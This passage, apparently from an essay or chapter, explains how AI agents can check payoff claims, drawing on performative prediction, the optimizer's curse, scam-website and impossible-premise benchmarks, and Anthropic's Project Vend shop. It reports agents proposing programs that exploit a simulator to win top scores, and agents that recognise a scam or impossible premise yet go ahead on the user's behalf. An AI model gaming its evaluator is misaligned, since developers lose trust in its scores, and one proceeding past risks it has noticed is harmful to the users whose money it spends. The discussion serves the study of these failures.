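Real outcomes can expose programs that exploit the simulator, depending on which programs the developers run. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 programs, and five of them exploit the simulator and receive its highest scores. Running 100 programs at random has only a 41 per cent chance of including any of the five, while running the ten with the highest predicted scores includes them all. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) adds the real results of a few top-rated proposals to the records its simulator learns from. But running only top-rated programs will never reveal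 a good program whose predicted score was too low, so some random tests are still worth running.

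## How to check a payoff claim, step by step

Developers can run a program to see whether its predicted score was right, but an agent usually has to accept or refuse an offer before it learns the outcome. It can still check the claim in a fixed order, with the cheapest checks first:

1. Restate the claim as a description of the world in which it comes true.
2. Compare that description with hard limits, such as the amount of money in existence or the speed of a chip.
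3. Work out what the payoff is worth in that world, once other people have reacted to the payment and to the agent's own action.
4. Ask what else could explain the claim.
5. Give the claim less weight, or look for more evidence, instead of rejecting it outright.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites to test AI agents that browse and buy for a user. One site sells a $200 investment plan with an advertised total return of 8,000 per cent, or $16,000, after 450 days. An agent restated these terms accurately and then confirmed the purchase.

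Restated as a description of a world, the claim is that somebody can multiply money by 80 in 15 months and wants strangers to supply the money. The restatement should also cover who else can buy the plan and whether they can reinvest, because the limits apply to the total. A customer who kept reinvesting would have $52 trillion after six terms, or seven and a half years, and about $4,200 trillion after the seventh, which is 33 years of world output. The plan therefore can't be open to everyone indefinitely. One customer might still receive $16,000, since a single payment of that size breaks no limit. It is also far too small to move prices, so it passes the third step.

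### When the agent's own action changes the price

Larger sums are different. Suppose an agent owns two million units of an asset with a market price of $10, and the price falls by $5 for each million it sells. If every buyer pays the final price, selling q million units brings in

Proceeds = q × (10 − 5q) million dollars

| Units sold | Value at the $10 price | Price after the sale | Actual proceeds |
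|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $5 million | $7.50 | $3.75 million |
| 1 million | $10 million | $5.00 | $5 million |
| 1.5 million | $15 million | $2.50 | $3.75 million |
| 2 million | $20 million | $0 | $0 |

A holding with a market value of $20 million can therefore raise at most $5 million. Selling gradually raises more, because early buyers pay more than late ones. The agent then collects $7.5 million for one million units and $10 million for two million, which is half the market value.

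The agent's forecast of the price and its decision about how much to sell depend on each other. Say it needs to raise $4.8 million. If it expects a price of $10, it sells 480,000 units, but the sale pushes the price down to $7.60 and raises only $3.65 million. If it plans again with $7.60, it sells 632,000 units and the price falls to $6.84. Further rounds give $6.49 and $6.30 and approach $6. At that price the agent sells 800,000 units, the price ends at $6, and the proceeds are $4.8 million. A forecast that comes true when the agent acts on it is a fixed point, here a solution of

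p = 10 − 5 × (4.8/p)

The equation has another solution, $4, at which the agent sells 1.2 million units. That forecast is just as accurate but requires the agent to sell 400,000 more units. If the agent needed $6 million, the equation would have no solution, so a claim that the holding covers a $6 million debt would be infeasible. The dilution formula for printed money likewise values a prize at the prices that follow the payment.

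In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed a similar requirement, called rational expectations, for forecasts in general. People's forecasts should agree, on average, with what the correct model of the economy predicts when they act on them. Farmers who expect last year's high wheat price to continue will plant more wheat and drive the price down. A farmer with rational expectations forecasts the price that will hold after everyone has planted.

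In 1976 Robert Lucas warned that economists were predicting the effects of new policies from patterns measured under old ones, even though people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The figure of $5 per million units has this weakness if it comes from ordinary sales. Buyers who learn that the agent must raise money by Friday may wait until Thursday, and the price will then fall further than past sales suggest.

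Machine learning has its own version of the problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Let D(θ) be the data that result when people act on the predictions of model θ, and let Loss(θ, D) be the model's average error on data D. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets out the two standards a model can meet:

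Stable: Loss(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Loss(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ

Optimal: Loss(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Loss(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

No other model has a lower loss than a stable model in the world that the stable model has produced. An optimal model has the lowest loss when we measure each model's loss in the world that model would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues prove when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Roughly, the world must not react too strongly to the predictions. In the asset sale, a one-dollar forecast error near $6 moves the resulting price by about 67 cents, so the error shrinks with each round. Near $4, it moves the price by $1.50, so the error grows. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant that slows the retraining to prevent large jumps.

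A stable prediction may still be a bad one to act on. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stability arrive at the worst possible model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape events and make predictions no practical test can distinguish from the outcomes, but asks whether they are useful. For the agent with the asset, forecasts of $6 and $4 both have zero error, so it should find every fixed point it can and choose between them by utility rather than accuracy.

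### Other explanations and further evidence

The $16,000 investment return has passed the first three steps, so everything depends on why somebody is offering it. An operator who could multiply money by 80 would have little reason to recruit strangers, since a bank loan would cost far less than 8,000 per cent. A fraudster has no other source of money. In odds form, Bayes's rule is

odds after the offer = odds before × P(offer | true) / P(offer | fraud)

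Suppose the odds that the operator has such a method start at 1 to 10,000. If an honest operator would open the plan to strangers one time in a hundred and a fraudster always would, an offer made to strangers lowers the odds to 1 to a million. The expected return on $200 is then 1.6 cents. An agent whose prior already falls with the size of a claim, as in the replies to Pascal's mugger, should not count the size against the offer again.

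To break even, the agent needs a probability of 200/16,000, or 1.25 per cent. It would therefore need evidence about 12,500 times as likely from an honest operator as from a fraudster. A successful test withdrawal is much weaker evidence than this, because many frauds pay out small sums early to attract larger ones. If half of all frauds do so, a successful withdrawal only doubles the odds that the operator is honest.

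The same arithmetic can favour accepting an odd offer. In *Project Vend*, a 2025 Anthropic experiment, the AI model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claude said it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. Ordering the cans was worthwhile if the chance of payment was above 15 per cent, even though the offer may have sounded like a joke. Claude could have removed nearly all the risk by asking for the money first. Anthropic later gave it a tool to collect payment before ordering.

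### Why the best-looking claim needs the most checking

The optimizer's curse, which leads planners to favour overrated actions, also affects an agent that compares many offers, even if nobody is lying. Suppose three investments are each worth $100, and each estimate is equally likely to be $20 too high or $20 too low. The highest estimate is $120 unless all three are too low, and that happens one time in eight:

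(7/8 × $120) + (1/8 × $80) = $115

The agent expects $115 on average and gets $100.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer’s curse*. They found that the disappointment shrinks when the true values lie further apart, because the option that looks best then usually is the best. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the simulated figures, but the pattern remained.

They recommend a Bayesian adjustment as a form of "disciplined skepticism". If similar options have an average value m with a standard deviation τ, and the estimate has an error with a standard deviation σ, then for bell curves

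Adjusted value = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

Karnofsky's adjustment for charities is a special case of this formula. If m = 100 and τ = 20, a vague claim of 150 with an error of 50 drops to about 107, while a careful claim of 130 with an error of 10 drops only to 124 and so ranks higher. If the agent adjusts every estimate this way and its assumptions are right, the payoff of the option it chooses no longer falls short of the adjusted estimate on average.

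The curse also suggests which claims to check when an agent can't check them all. Suppose five claims have stated values of 1,000, 300, 120, 110 and 90. The agent checks the first and finds it worthless, then finds that the second is really worth 115. The claim of 120 could still beat that, so the agent checks it too and finds it is worth 100. The agent can then stop, because neither remaining claim reaches 115. This saves two of the five checks, and would save far more with a thousand claims, but it assumes that claims never understate their value.

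### Promised rewards and the quality of work

People have been promising language models money since at least late 2023, when a social media post suggested that tips improve the answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this with promised tips of $1 to $1,000. In 2025, Lennart Meincke and colleagues found that promising a model $1,000 or a trillion dollars did not reliably change its accuracy on hard exam questions.

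In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. The models got 68.6 per cent right when the instructions promised 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1 per cent when the instructions ruled out payment. The researchers suggest that a model has no effort to adjust and always does its best.

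That explanation doesn't fit the results of a test in Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). Seven models first ranked outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities. They then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if their work won. Judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than no stated outcome. The models were capable of better work, because when the prompt simply urged them to do well, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time, and it was clearly better in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

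A model's self-reports can change without a matching change in its performance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a money prompt raised one small model's pre-task self-rating from 81 to 85, while its performance fell slightly from 5.11 to 5.01.

None of these results shows that a model recognises an impossible offer. A model's accuracy would stay the same whether it disbelieved the promise, believed it but had no use for money, or never considered it. Neither an offer of $1,000 nor one of a trillion dollars changed accuracy, which suggests that the models were not assessing whether anyone could pay. To test recognition, researchers need tasks in which the right action depends on whether the claim is possible.

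### Noticing a problem and going ahead anyway

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 such tasks. Each asks for a plan or calculation that rests on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that can lead the model to start calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of the tasks, and the worst in 8.8 per cent. The researchers selected tasks that a strong model had failed, so everyday failure rates are probably much lower.

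GLM-5.1 recognised the problem and complied anyway in 44 per cent of all tasks. The researchers later asked four models about the premise in cases of this kind, without the surrounding task, and the models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. They had the knowledge to reject the plan but did not apply it while working on it.

Agents showed the same gap on the scam websites. Depending on the model, they completed the fraudulent transaction on 11 to 35 per cent of the sites. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97 per cent of the scams, and 95 per cent of those that had deceived them earlier. In 220 of the 492 cases of deception, the agent mentioned a specific risk before it went ahead. Agents often gave the user's request as their reason, as if an instruction to invest $200 also approved whatever terms the site imposed.

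The six models completed 28 per cent of the scams that asked for payment but only 2 per cent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. Wu, Liu and colleagues made sure a warning sign appeared before the final step, but real scams may not include one. Most of the models were smaller, cheaper versions, so the strongest current models may do better.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested agents as customers in a simulated market where some businesses advertised false awards and invented reviews. These claims drew extra payments from several weaker models but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 always did. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer avoids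 the optimizer's curse because it doesn't select the offer with the highest estimated value, but it rewards sellers more for answering quickly than for offering a better deal.

Anthropic's shop improved when checking became mandatory. In the first phase, Claude quoted prices for metal cubes without research and sold them below cost. In the second, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer versions of Claude had to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Claude was still gullible about claims that the procedure did not cover, and it believed an employee who said, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the shop's AI chief executive.

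### What checking costs

Checking takes computing time, but an early check can save more than it uses. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often keep working on impossible tasks, and that agents that stop early use less computation. No model in the study was best at both completing possible tasks and abandoning impossible ones.

A stricter agent also turns down some honest offers, as the hardware limit would if it ignored faster ways to multiply matrices. The scam tests give a rough rate of exchange. Adding one sentence to the user's request, a reminder that some websites may be scams, cut deception by 24 percentage points and completed tasks on honest sites by 3. If s is the share of sites that are scams, L the loss from a scam and G the gain from an honest task, the warning is worthwhile when

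s × 0.24 × L > (1 − s) × 0.03 × G

If a scam costs the user $200 and an honest purchase is worth $10 to them, this holds when more than about 0.6 per cent of sites are scams. If the loss and the gain are equal, the threshold is 11 per cent.

The form of the check also matters. Wu, Xue and colleagues tried three added instructions on two models, and all three helped. The most effective was to verify that the task was feasible, with no method specified. The least effective was to give an explicit verdict before continuing. The researchers suspect that models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then ignored it, so an agent could write out all five steps without changing its decision.

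The hardest problem to measure is a checker making the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's claims are wrong. If an independent checker misses one in ten of these, 1 per cent of all claims are wrong and get through. If a copy of the same model misses eight in ten, the figure is 8 per cent, and asking more copies hardly helps. Similar models can also miss the same errors. In the tests with impossible premises, the weaker open models tended to fail on the same tasks.

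Anthropic appointed a second AI agent as the shop's chief executive, partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents also welcomed a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. Anthropic attributes the agents' shared blind spots to their running on the same underlying model.

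A checker needs information that would still be reliable if the claim were wrong. The robot with the faulty shower sensor, for example, needed reports from other rooms. The shop's inventory system was a simple source of such information, because Anthropic changed it so that the shopkeeper could always see what it had paid for each item. An agent that can see it paid $80 for a metal cube can tell without a second opinion that $60 is too low a price.
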